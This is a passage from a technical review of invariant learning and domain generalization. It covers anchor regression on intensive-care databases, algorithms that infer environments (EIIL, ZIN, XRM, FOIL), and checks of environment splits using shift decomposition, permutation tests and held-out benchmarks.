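Londschien and colleagues used six core databases for training and testing and kept three for testing only: the Chinese children's hospital, a Chinese database of patients with suspected infections, and the Chicago network. They chose these three in advance as the most unusual. To test on a core database, they trained on the other five.

They predicted four outcomes: lactate four hours ahead, circulatory failure within eight hours, creatinine 24 hours ahead and acute kidney injury within 48 hours. They used linear anchor regression and also introduced anchor boosting, which applies the same penalty to a model built from decision trees.

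Anchor boosting produced the 1% and 3% reductions in creatinine error described at the start. The reductions of about 1% were on eICU, a Swiss hospital, the older Boston records and the Chicago network. Linear anchor regression produced gains of 1–3% in Salzburg and at the two Chinese hospitals. For kidney injury, anchor boosting improved the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, by about 1% on some databases and 4% at the children's hospital. For lactate and circulatory failure, the penalty helped on only some databases.

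Londschien and colleagues argue that such small percentages matter because accuracy improves slowly as a hospital collects data from more patients. So on some databases, the gain was as large as that from doubling the number of local patients.

The largest percentage gain, for creatinine at the children's hospital, was one of the least useful because fewer than 100 local patients were enough to match the anchor model. The hospital's database contains about 12,500 patients from 2010 to 2018, so the hospital could collect data on 100 patients in about a month. For most of the core databases, the external data were as useful as about 1,500 to 15,000 local patients, and they stopped helping once a hospital had 10,000 to 50,000 patients of its own.

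It is less clear that the gains come from comparing databases. To predict lactate, Londschien and colleagues also tried anchors based on admission type, insurance, ward and year, on diagnosis codes, and on individual patients. With linear anchor regression, each of these anchors could improve predictions for Salzburg, Chicago and the children's hospital. The diagnosis codes helped even though hospitals usually assign them at the end of a stay, which violates the theory's assumption that nothing in the system influences the anchor.

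Londschien and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates such violations. Alternatively, the anchor penalty may partly act as ordinary regularization, which keeps coefficients small however the data are split. In the linear models, increasing the ordinary penalty tenfold reduced the best anchor penalty about tenfold, so the two may have overlapping effects. Repeating the experiment with patients assigned to random groups would help distinguish these explanations.

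### Hospitals in one American program

Results within eICU are less encouraging. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared pooled training with seven other methods, including IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO. They predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, training on the Midwest, West and Northeast and testing on the South, whose patients seemed the most distinct.

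Pooled training scored an AUROC of 0.879 in the South, while a model trained on southern patients scored 0.852, probably because it had fewer patients. Crossing regions caused no loss for an invariance method to repair, and none of the seven methods beat pooled training. Stronger invariance penalties significantly reduced accuracy.

Later experiments on eICU left out one hospital at a time and also split patients by their characteristics. If a group differs from the others, a model with access to its data should outperform one without. Models with access did no better, possibly because the database's sampling and record harmonization had removed relevant differences.

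These results seem to conflict with those of Singh and colleagues, who found that the predictors differed significantly between every pair of hospitals and every pair of regions. But those differences may be mostly covariate shift, which gives ICP useful variation and does little harm to pooled training. They also found that the size of the difference in predictors correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy. They trained each model on a single hospital, whereas a model trained on many eICU hospitals transfers well to new ones.

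The databases of Londschien and colleagues come from three continents and several record systems, so an invariance method has more to correct. But larger differences between sites do not guarantee a benefit. Zhang and colleagues also trained models on chest X-rays from American datasets and tested them on PadChest, the only dataset from outside the United States. For pneumonia, pooled training scored 0.718, well below the 0.841 of a model trained on PadChest. CORAL reached 0.756, but the pooled score varied by 0.053 between repetitions, and no method was consistently better than pooled training across the X-ray tasks. The share of images labeled as pneumonia ranged from 1.3% to 7.4% across the four datasets. This could reflect different patients or different labeling. If the labeling differs, the site affects Y.

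Zhang and colleagues added a false predictor to the eICU data to create a shift of known size. The predictor was a copy of the outcome, but it was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions and for 90% in the South.

| Method | Settings chosen on training regions | Settings chosen on a separate group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.305 | 0.678 |
| IRM | 0.347 | 0.733 |
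| Pooled training without the false predictor | 0.879 | 0.871 |

The separate group came from hospitals with no recorded region, and the false predictor was wrong for half of its patients, which made it useless there. Choosing the settings on this group helped far more than replacing pooled training with IRM. An analyst with one unusual site may gain more by using it to choose between models than by adding an invariance penalty. In another test with an artificial predictor, making the training regions differ more raised the score of pooled training from 0.388 to 0.556. More varied sites can therefore help even without an invariance method.

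Zhang and colleagues also simulated selective admission by removing patients until the relation between sex and death differed between regions. In the Midwest, 80% of the remaining men and 5% of the remaining women died, compared with 10% and 50% in the South. No method consistently outperformed pooled training. With settings chosen on the training regions, pooled training scored 0.766 without the patient's sex as an input and 0.652 with it. Including sex made predictions worse because its relation to death depended on how each region selected patients.

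### Environmental monitoring sites

Data from weather or carbon emissions sensor networks divide naturally by measuring location. *Distributed Dynamic Invariant Causal Prediction in Environmental Time Series* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats each location as an environment and keeps its raw data on site. Locations can differ in microclimate, sensor calibration and local interventions, and these differences may be unrecorded.

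DisDy-ICPT has two stages. First, each location sends summary statistics to a central server, which tests for links between variables, rules out those that appear to come from confounding between locations, and penalizes those that are inconsistent across locations. The locations then jointly train a neural network that estimates how the remaining links change over time. Unlike ICP, which reports the intersection of accepted sets, DisDy-ICPT outputs a causal graph of all the variables.

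Hao and colleagues illustrate the problem with two variables that both depend on V1:

$$V_2=0.5V_1+0.2a+b,\qquad V_3=0.2V_1+0.4a+c.$$

The values of a, b and c are constant at each location. The first location has a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and c = 0.5, and the second has the same values with the signs reversed. Hao and colleagues describe a as a confounder because it affects both variables, and b and c as harmless because each affects only one.

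With only two locations, however, b and c also create a false covariance between V2 and V3. The local terms add 0.22 to V2 and 0.54 to V3 at the first location and subtract the same amounts at the second, so pooling equal numbers of records from each creates a false covariance of 0.22 × 0.54 ≈ 0.119. Of this, b and c alone contribute 0.100, while a alone contributes less than 0.001. Any two constants that differ between two places are perfectly correlated across them. With many locations, the effects of unrelated constants would tend to average out, but the effect of a would remain.

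Subtracting each location's average from its records removes all three constants, even with only two locations. This fails if the local influence varies over time, as a microclimate does. DisDy-ICPT tries to handle such changes by repeating its tests at regular intervals and filtering out results that appear only briefly. It assumes that no hidden confounder operates within a single location, and a passing storm that affects two sensors at the same site would violate that assumption.

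Hao and colleagues report that their method recovers causal links better on simulated data and on CausalTime, a benchmark of realistic simulated series. On real energy data, forecasts that used the estimated graph had lower errors than those of black-box models trained across the same locations. Better forecasts are only indirect evidence that the graph is correct. The paper also appears to be an unfinished draft, since its abstract refers to competing methods as "baseline methods A and B".

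## Letting an algorithm find the split

Sometimes an analyst has no usable environment label. People who assemble large datasets often merge sources without noting where each record came from, and a hospital may withhold the ward or device to protect patients' privacy. A label that does exist may be too coarse.

*Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has a background (grass or water) and a photographer's signature (Irma or Eric). In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are in water, but Irma's signature is on 90% of the cat photographs in one environment and only 10% in the other. The dogs have the opposite pattern in each environment. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is unstable, while the background looks invariant. But each environment mixes two settings, one with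 every cat in water and one with every cat on grass. An algorithm that recovered these settings would show that the background is unstable too.

The search for a better split is circular, as Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025) point out in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*. The analyst needs environments to learn which relations are unstable, but choosing good environments requires already knowing this. Every algorithm therefore starts from some assumption about what the unstable relations look like.

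### Environment inference for invariant learning

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from the assumption that an ordinary model relies on unstable relations. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model f on the pooled data.
2. Keep f fixed and give each record i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to each of two groups. Choose the probabilities that make IRM's penalty as large as possible.
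3. Train a new model from scratch with IRM or GroupDRO, using the two groups as environments.

The second step maximizes the size of the gradient

$$\nabla_w\ \frac1n\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),\,y_i\big)\Big|_{w=1},$$

where ℓ is the loss on one record. IRM's usual penalty squares this gradient for each group.

In the colored digits example, color matches the label in 85% of the training images and shape in only 75%, so pooled training relies on color. EIIL then tends to put the images whose color matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. The relationship between color and label reverses between the groups, while shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, so IRM drops color and keeps shape. On test images with misleading colors, EIIL was 68.4% accurate, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for pooled training. The original environments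 differ less, because color matches the label in 80% of the images in one and 90% in the other.

EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature, which here is color. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels, which determines how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% wrong labels, EIIL did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. With less than 10%, the reference model relied on shape, and EIIL failed although pooled training did well. When they forced the reference model to use only color, EIIL did well at every level of label noise.

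### Two explanations of the same data

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that this dependence on assumptions is unavoidable. Their example uses the same percentages as the colored digits. The table gives two ways the data could have arisen, each with two environments of equal size.

| | Shape causes the label | Color causes the label |
|---|---|---|
| How often shape matches the label | 75% and 75% | 80% and 70% |
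| How often color matches the label | 80% and 90% | 85% and 85% |
| Both match in the pooled data | 63.75% | 63.75% |
| Only shape matches | 11.25% | 11.25% |
| Only color matches | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| Neither matches | 3.75% | 3.75% |

The pooled data are identical, so no algorithm given only images and labels can identify which feature is stable, but IRM can if it is also given the environment labels. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that for any process of this kind, another process with different invariant features produces the same data distribution.

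They also built both versions and tested them on images where the non-causal feature matched the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Accuracy when shape is the cause | Accuracy when color is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| IRM with recorded environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |

EIIL dropped color in both versions, which was right in the first and wrong in the second.

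### Splitting on the prediction error

Bühlmann's rule is that an estimated partition is safe only if it does not involve descendants of Y. EIIL breaks this rule because the prediction errors it uses depend on Y. For large datasets, Creager and colleagues use a shortcut that sorts on Y directly. It groups records with similar predictions, then puts the positive outcomes in one environment and the negative ones in the other.

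Hospital A from the three-variable example shows the possible damage. Its patients all come from one distribution, with Y = X1 + noise, so there are no environments to find. If the reference model predicts Y from X1 with squared-error loss, EIIL separates patients whose predictions were too close to the average from those whose predictions were too far from it. The slope of Y on X1 is then 1 + 2/π ≈ 1.64 in the first group and 1 − 2/π ≈ 0.36 in the second, although one extra point of X1 still raises every patient's Y by one point. If the reference model also uses X2, the slope on X1 is 1.37 in the first group and 0.63 in the second, and the slope on X2 is 0.91 in the first and 0.42 in the second, so neither predictor looks stable.

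Shape predicted the label equally well in both groups of colored digits only because color is equally reliable for both labels. If color instead matched the label in 95% of images with label 1 and 75% of images with label 0, the split would make shape, the stable feature, look unstable. Among images whose shape indicates label 1, 79% would have that label in the group where color matches the label, but only 38% in the group where it doesn't.

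A split that would invalidate ICP can still be useful for training when the goal is robust prediction rather than a list of causes, as it was on the colored digits. Creager and colleagues judge EIIL mainly by its accuracy on the groups where pooled training does worst, and Matymov and colleagues note that their guarantees for prediction do not require any invariant relation to exist. But aiming for prediction does not get around the impossibility result, because EIIL also predicted poorly when color was the cause, with 17.8% accuracy.

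### Other ways to form the groups

Liu, Hu and colleagues propose heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), a method that repeatedly revises its estimate of which features are unstable. It gives each feature a weight between 0 and 1 based on how stable the feature seems. It then alternates between using the apparently unstable features to form groups and comparing the groups to update the weights. Better groups should reveal more unstable features, and these should in turn improve the groups. The method still needs unstable features to differ more between groups than causal features do, an assumption that Lin and colleagues say may not hold.

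*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) introduces XRM to address a practical weakness of EIIL and similar methods. A reference model that trains for too long memorizes its training data and stops making informative mistakes. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with artificial backgrounds, the accuracy of earlier methods on the hardest group fell from 79% to 68% without exact early stopping. To choose when to stop, the analyst needs environment labels for some records, but the algorithm is supposed to supply those labels.

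XRM trains two networks, each on a random half of the data, and checks each one on the half it has not seen. If a network confidently misclassifies an unseen record, XRM often replaces that record's label with the mistaken prediction, so that the other network learns the same mistake. For C classes and a confidence of p, the probability of replacement is

$$\frac{C}{C-1}\Big(p-\frac1C\Big).$$

With two classes, a wrong prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label 80% of the time. Both networks increasingly rely on easy, unstable features. XRM then puts every record that either network gets wrong in one environment and the rest in the other. It chooses the networks' settings by counting replaced labels, so it doesn't require known environments, but it works only if the confident mistakes come from unstable features.

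Other methods form groups without using a reference model's errors. *Decorr* (2026) looks for subsets of the data in which the predictors are only weakly correlated with each other. *Invariant Structure Learning for Better Generalization and Causal Explainability* (2022) clusters the data when its sources are unknown, and *A Unified Invariant Learning Framework for Graph Classification* (2025) uses K-means clustering.

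Clustering on the predictors is risky because some of them may be effects of Y, as Pfister and colleagues warned. If an algorithm splits hospital A's records on a combination of X1 and X2, the set {X1, X2} passes ICP's test but {X1} alone generally fails. ICP would then report both variables as causes, although X2 is an effect of Y.

### FOIL for time series

Neighboring dates usually share conditions, so an algorithm can use closeness in time as well as prediction errors. *Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) introduces FOIL, which works with any neural forecasting network. Each record pairs a window of past values X with the h values Y that follow it.

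FOIL first changes the loss. Events missing from the data, such as a new epidemic, can shift or stretch future values and make a stable relation look unstable. FOIL therefore standardizes the actual and the predicted future values before comparing them:

$$\ell_{\text{suf}}=\frac1h\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(\frac{Y_j-\mu_Y}{\sigma_Y}-\frac{\hat Y_j-\mu_{\hat Y}}{\sigma_{\hat Y}}\right)^2 .$$

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation within the future window. This removes the effect of an unrecorded event only if the event shifts or rescales the whole window uniformly.

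FOIL then alternates between finding environments and training the network:

1. Keep the network's features fixed and fit a separate regressor to the records in each current environment.
2. Move every record to the environment whose regressor predicts it best.
3. Replace each record's label with the most common label among the records within r time steps of it.
4. After repeating these steps, retrain the network to have a low error that varies little between environments.
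5. Return to the first step with the new features.

The training loss in step 4 also includes the ordinary forecasting error, because the standardized loss does not depend on the level and scale of the forecast. Only the shared model makes the final forecasts, so future dates don't need an environment label.

Step 2 uses Y, so without the vote in step 3 it can separate points by their noise. Suppose a simpler version of the procedure fits two lines to data where Y = X + noise at all times and the noise is independent with variance 1. It can settle on lines 0.80 above and below the true one, because it fits each line to the points on its own side. A vote among 11 neighboring points reduces these false offsets to about 0.20, since a point's own noise then has little influence on its label. The vote probably helps less in FOIL, because neighboring records share most of their future values.

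Liu and colleagues' tests support this reasoning. On all four datasets, FOIL with inferred environments but no vote did worse than FOIL with a single environment. Removing the standardized loss reduced performance the most.

The table shows the mean squared error of the forecasting network Informer with different additions. RevIN standardizes each input window and undoes this in the forecast, without using environments. For IRM, Liu and colleagues cut the training period into two to ten segments of equal length.

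| Method | Exchange rates | Influenza | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| IRM, equal time segments | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 3.251 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| IRM + RevIN | 0.160 | 1.328 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
| EIIL + RevIN | 0.170 | 1.205 | 0.097 | 0.343 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

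Standardization alone accounts for most of the improvement. FOIL's errors are still about 9–13% lower than the best competitor's, but this lead reflects both its loss and its environments. Inferred environments beat equal time segments on three of the four datasets when RevIN is not used, but on only two when it is.

FOIL split the influenza data into two environments, one mainly of winter weeks and the other mainly of summer weeks. The H1N1 pandemic of 2009–2010 fell more in the winter environment. This split makes sense, but an analyst could get a similar one from the calendar without using Y. Equal time segments of a year or more mix the seasons, so a split by season would be a better baseline for measuring how much the inference adds.

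### Restricting the search to auxiliary variables

Lin and colleagues follow their impossibility result with a method, ZIN, that also searches for the split that reveals the most instability, but allows the split to depend only on auxiliary variables Z, such as time or location. A small network ρ turns Z into environment labels. A penalty measures how much the error falls when each environment gets its own classifier. ZIN chooses ρ to increase this penalty and the features to decrease it.

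Two conditions determine whether Z is suitable. With X_v for the invariant features and H for entropy, they are

$$H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)\quad\text{for every }\rho,$$

$$H(Y\mid X_k)-H(Y\mid X_k,\rho(Z))\ge C>0\quad\text{for some }\rho,\ \text{for each unstable feature }X_k.$$

The first condition is the usual invariance condition, applied to every split the algorithm could make from Z. It excludes any Z that is a direct cause or a direct effect of Y. The second condition resembles Patel's descendant activation and requires some split on Z to expose each unstable feature. Lin and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, ZIN finds the right features if both conditions hold and can choose wrong ones if either fails. The first condition always fails if the algorithm may give each record its own label, as EIIL does.

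In a simulation where one feature's reliability changed halfway through the record, ZIN, using only the time index, reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment. This was almost the same as IRM with the true periods (85.5%). Pooled training reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

Lin and colleagues also predicted the prices of houses built after 1950 from those of houses built between 1900 and 1950. ZIN, with the year of construction as Z, had a mean squared error of 0.334, compared with 0.446 for IRM on five fixed decades, 0.476 for pooled training and 0.963 for EIIL. They expressed each price relative to those of other houses built in the same year, which removes the year's direct effect on the average price. Without this step, the year might have violated the first condition.

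The choice of Z affects accuracy. When trained on satellite data from other continents to classify land cover in Africa, ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as Z and 62.5% with climate. EIIL, which used neither, reached 64.8%, and pooled training reached 58.3%. Lin and colleagues say climate did worse because it is directly informative about land cover, but location is also informative about land cover.

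When the task was to recognize smiles in photographs, accuracy on the worst group rose from 47.6% with one auxiliary attribute to 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% when given each person's gender, the source of the false correlation. One of the seven attributes was high cheekbones, which may be partly an effect of smiling, so this test may not satisfy the conditions.

*RiskTraf* (2026) applies a similar approach to traffic forecasting, but forms environments from past road speed and occupancy instead of prediction errors. Future traffic flow cannot influence these measurements, but earlier flow can, so persistent noise could cause the same problem as in the factory example.

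### Generating environments for causal discovery

In *A step towards the applicability of algorithms based on invariant causal learning*, Guerrero Santillan (2023) tries to create environments for ICP. For each predictor, the method fits a decision tree that predicts Y from that predictor alone. The tree cuts the predictor's range into intervals with different average outcomes, and each interval becomes an environment. ICP then runs on these environments, and the method keeps the predictor only if it appears in every accepted set.

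On three small simulated datasets, the method found all the causal links, and at most 4% of its findings were false. On two larger ones, it found 73% and 60% of the links, with 11% and 10% of its findings false. A version that ran ICP on groups of five variables and counted votes found all the links, but 8% and 21% of its findings were false.

These results do not mean that the method can distinguish causes from effects. Splitting on a predictor makes every set that contains it pass, so ICP in effect tests only whether the predictor adds information about Y that the others lack. An effect of Y can also add such information. In hospital A, a tree with two intervals would split X1 and X2 near zero. ICP reports X1 after the first split and X2 after the second (see the earlier table of cuts), so the method would keep both. Guerrero Santillan acknowledges that the method cannot find the direction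 of a causal link. The low rates of false findings are therefore hard to explain unless the scoring ignored direction.

### Inferred and recorded environments compared

Most direct comparisons predate 2025 and use benchmarks with a known false correlation. The table gives accuracy on the hardest group, using GroupDRO for final training whenever environments are available. The six-dataset average comes from Pezeshki and colleagues' results and excludes the colored digits.

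| Test | No environments | Recorded environments | Inferred environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, EIIL (2021) | 60.3% | 84.6% | 78.7% |
| Toxic online comments, EIIL (2021) | 61.6% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Average of six datasets, XRM (2024) | 71.3% | 80.9% | 78.6% |
| Colored digits, XRM (2024) | 10.0% | 10.2% | 69.5% |

Inferred environments recovered much of the benefit of recorded ones, but clearly beat them only on the colored digits. In both recorded environments of that dataset, color matches the label in most images, so focusing on the environment where the model does worse does not discourage it from using color. Across all seven datasets that Pezeshki and colleagues tested, XRM averaged 77.3% and the recorded environments 70.8%, but the colored digits account for the whole lead. EIIL's result on the online comments also benefited from known groups in the validation data, which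 Creager and colleagues used for tuning.

More recently, Matymov and colleagues tested a method that learns environments by altering the data. The analyst specifies a family of transformations, such as rotating an image or changing how strongly color matches the label. The algorithm learns how often to use each one while it trains the model. On the colored digits, IRM's accuracy rose from 66.8% with the usual fixed environments to 72.3% with learned ones. A hand-picked pair of environments that differed more than the usual ones did almost as well, at 72.2%.

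This improvement depends on prior knowledge, because an analyst who lets the algorithm vary the color already knows that color is the unstable feature. The largest gain, from 65.8% to 94.2% on rotated digits, has a simpler explanation, since standard IRM trained on images at two angles, while the learned version could generate every angle in the test. On Waterbirds, learning the environments raised GroupDRO's accuracy on the hardest group from 86.0% to 87.8% with one network and left it at 78.0% with a smaller one.

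The method's guarantee covers only test conditions similar to the learned ones. If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of difference) between the learned and test distributions of environments is at most ρ, the bound on the average test loss increases by √(ρ/2). The increase is 0.1 at ρ = 0.02 and 0.5 at ρ = 0.5. If the test distribution includes a condition that the learned distribution never produces, the divergence is infinite and the bound does not apply. Analysts of hospital or market records seldom know a transformation that would turn one setting into another.

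*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (2025) assigns recorded trajectories to environments instead. It searches for the assignment and model parameters that together give the lowest error, without knowing the number of environments. Assigning each trajectory as a whole limits the effect of noise at any single time point, but the assignment still depends on the outcomes.

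*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) tests constructed environments before relying on them. It requires at least one predictor to have at least 0.05 nats of mutual information with the environment label, and its weakest split reached 0.396. It also checks whether the label's association with Y runs through the predictors. A split that passes both tests can still be unsafe for ICP, because the label may be computed from an effect of Y that is among the predictors, as X2 is in hospital A.

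## Checking a split before and after training

An analyst can check any split, whether it comes from hospital records or an algorithm, in six steps: draw the causal graph, measure how X differs between environments, separate covariate shift from concept shift, compare the split with random ones, try other plausible partitions, and hold out whole environments. Each step can expose a particular fault, but a split that passes all six may still be invalid.

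### The causal graph and the differences in X

The graph comes first because the later steps depend on it and it cannot be derived from the data. It should include the predictors, the outcome Y, the environment label and any unrecorded variables that might matter. The graph shows whether Y could influence the label, whether the label can affect Y other than through a recorded predictor, and which predictors the label changes. For a split by year of admission, a new drug adds a path from year to recovery that bypasses the predictors, unless the records include the drug. Leaving out an arrow is an assumption. The data cannot confirm it but can sometimes contradict it, for example when ICP rejects every set of predictors.

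To measure how much the predictors differ between environments, the analyst can train a classifier to predict the environment from them and test it on held-out records. An AUROC near 0.5 means the environments look alike, so there is little for an invariance method to compare. An AUROC near 1 means they barely overlap, so few records are comparable.

The analyst should repeat this for single predictors, especially possible causes of Y. In the three-variable example, the instrument reading X2 has variance 3 in hospital A and 5 in both B and C. B differs from A in its patients and C differs from A in its equipment, but these changes can't be distinguished from the variance of X2 alone. The variance of X1 is 1 in A and C but 3 in B, which shows that the cause changes only in B.

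Splitting census data by state produces different shifts from splitting it by year. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) compares American survey data from 2014 to 2018 and finds that the predictors shift more between states, while the outcome shifts more between years. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) examines how much each predictor contributes to a model's predictions. For a model trained on California data from 2014, these contributions changed least in California in 2018 and more in the other states. A split by state therefore gives an invariance method more variation in the predictors than a split by year.

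Statistical significance is a poor measure of such differences in large datasets, because a test can detect differences too small to matter. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) uses samples of 30,000 students a year from a Brazilian university entrance exam, and its tests detect every kind of shift in every year after 2017.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

A model's error can rise in a new environment because difficult cases are more common there or because the relation between X and Y is different. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, separate the two with a method called DISDE. Let P be the training environment, Q the new one, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) the model's average error in each among records with predictors x. Let S be a distribution of X concentrated on values that are common in both. The increase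 in error is then

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big).$$

The outer terms each compare two mixes of patients under the same relation, so they measure covariate shift. The middle term compares the two relations on the same mix of patients, so it measures concept shift.

Suppose 80% of patients at hospital P are mildly ill and 20% severely ill, and hospital Q has the reverse. A model is wrong for 10% of mild and 30% of severe cases at P, and for 15% and 40% at Q. Its overall error rises from 14% at P to 35% at Q. Cai and colleagues give each x a weight in S proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are its frequencies in P and Q. In this example, the weights make half the cases mild and half severe. On this mix the error is 20% at P and 27.5% at Q. Concept shift accounts for that 7.5-point difference,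 and covariate shift accounts for the other 13.5 points of the 21-point rise. With many predictors, the analyst estimates the weights from a classifier that distinguishes P from Q.

DISDE can compare relations only where the environments overlap. If Q includes a type of patient absent from P, DISDE attributes the model's errors on those patients to covariate shift, even if their outcomes follow a different rule.

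A large concept shift does not make a split invalid either. A model trained at hospital A gives X1 and X2 equal weight, and its squared error doubles from 0.5 at A to 1 at hospital C, where the equipment is poorer. DISDE would attribute about 80% of the increase to concept shift. The split is still valid because the equipment does not act on Y, and the variation it causes shows that X2 is unstable. A model that uses only X1 has an error of 1 at both hospitals. The analyst should therefore repeat the decomposition with candidate sets of causes in place of X, which Cai and colleagues' method allows. Concept shift that remains for every set is a warning that the environment label may act on Y or share a hidden cause with it.

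In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied DISDE to census and traffic data. They found 169 pairs of environments where a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy when moved from one to the other. In 87% of these pairs, concept shift caused more than half of the loss. The table shows some of their census examples.

| Outcome | Training and test data | Accuracy lost (points) | Share from concept shift |
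|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income | California, South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

Predictors also differ a lot between states, but this doesn't necessarily raise a model's error. Covariate shift caused most of the loss only in the comparison over time.

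Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables explain much of the concept shift. When they added a language variable to the income data, the loss between California and Puerto Rico fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points. Recording such a variable can also repair a split for ICP, because place then affects income through a recorded predictor.

### Random splits and other plausible partitions

An invariance method may improve predictions for reasons unrelated to the environments. To check, the analyst shuffles the environment labels, keeping the size of each environment the same, and repeats the whole analysis perhaps 199 times. If the gain over pooled training is larger with the real labels than with any of the shuffled ones, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. If shuffled labels do equally well, the penalty is probably acting as ordinary regularization. Regularization remains a possible explanation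 for some of the anchor regression results in intensive care.

When reassigning records to test a split, the analyst should keep together those that depend on each other. For a split of hospitals into two regions, this means reassigning whole hospitals. Eight hospitals can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03. With six hospitals in two groups of three, there are only 10 ways, and the smallest possible p-value is 0.1. In a time series, the analyst should move whole blocks of dates, because shuffling single dates would destroy the dependence between neighbors.

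Beating random splits shows that the environments differ, but not that the difference is legitimate. Sorting records by Y would beat random splits easily.

Trying other plausible partitions can reveal some invalid ones, and there are usually many to choose from. For example, *ShapShift* (2026) divides census data by state and year into 255 distributions, which form 32,385 pairs. The analyst should pick a few partitions in advance, preferably ones that are valid for different reasons, and correct for the number tried.

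ICP can report different variables for different valid partitions. For example, it may identify X1 from hospitals A and B but nothing from A and C, because the patients at A and C are alike. Comparing the sets of variables that ICP accepts is a better way to check the partitions. Apart from test errors, ICP accepts the set of true causes under every valid partition, so if no set is accepted under all the partitions tried, at least one partition or a shared assumption is wrong.

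Agreement between partitions is weaker evidence. Suppose an analyst combines the valid comparison of hospitals A and B with an invalid split of hospital A's records at X2 = 0. The valid comparison accepts {X1} and {X1, X2}, and the invalid split accepts {X2} and {X1, X2}. Both accept {X1, X2}, so the analyst sees no conflict, but keeping only that set would mean reporting X2, an effect of Y, as a cause. A hidden confounder can also affect two partitions in the same way. If frailty and acute illness vary together both between regions and between years, both partitions support the same biased coefficient.

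### Holding out whole environments

The analyst should hold out whole environments, one or more for choosing the settings and another for a single final test. A random tenth of the records cannot show whether a model will work elsewhere, because those records contain the same unstable relations as the training data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that accuracy on such validation records often does not match accuracy in a new environment, and attributes this to false correlations in the validation data. When the environments are time periods, the held-out ones should come last, because a model trained on 2014 and 2016 can interpolate to predict 2015 but cannot interpolate to predict the future.

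*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) used DomainBed, a suite of seven image benchmarks, to measure how much this choice matters. The table gives the accuracy in new environments of models trained on pooled data. The last column is the average without the colored digits.

| Data used to choose the settings | All seven | Colored digits | Other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused records from the training environments | 67.0% | 52.0% | 69.5% |
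| Each training environment, left out in turn | 63.8% | 34.2% | 68.7% |
| The test environment itself | 68.9% | 58.5% | 70.7% |

The last row uses information that an analyst would not have. When the study treated all algorithms the same way, pooled training did about as well as the best of eight alternatives. The study concludes that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

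When there are few environments, leaving out each one in turn may select settings that aren't the best for the final model. In the procedure *SAND-mask* (2021) describes, every trial model trains on one environment fewer than the final model. With three training environments, each trial model has only two, and linear IRM can then rule out one unstable feature instead of two, by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count.

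### Benchmarks with natural splits

In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) tested invariance methods on records split by date, training on earlier periods and testing on later ones. Each environment was a window of L consecutive periods, so a record of T periods gave T − L + 1 windows. The table shows accuracy in percent, except for death in hospital, where it shows AUROC times 100.

| Task | Pooled, training periods | Pooled, later periods | IRM, later periods | CORAL, later periods |
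|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender in yearbook photographs | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 |
| Land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 |
| Topic of news headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 |
| Field of scientific preprints | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 |

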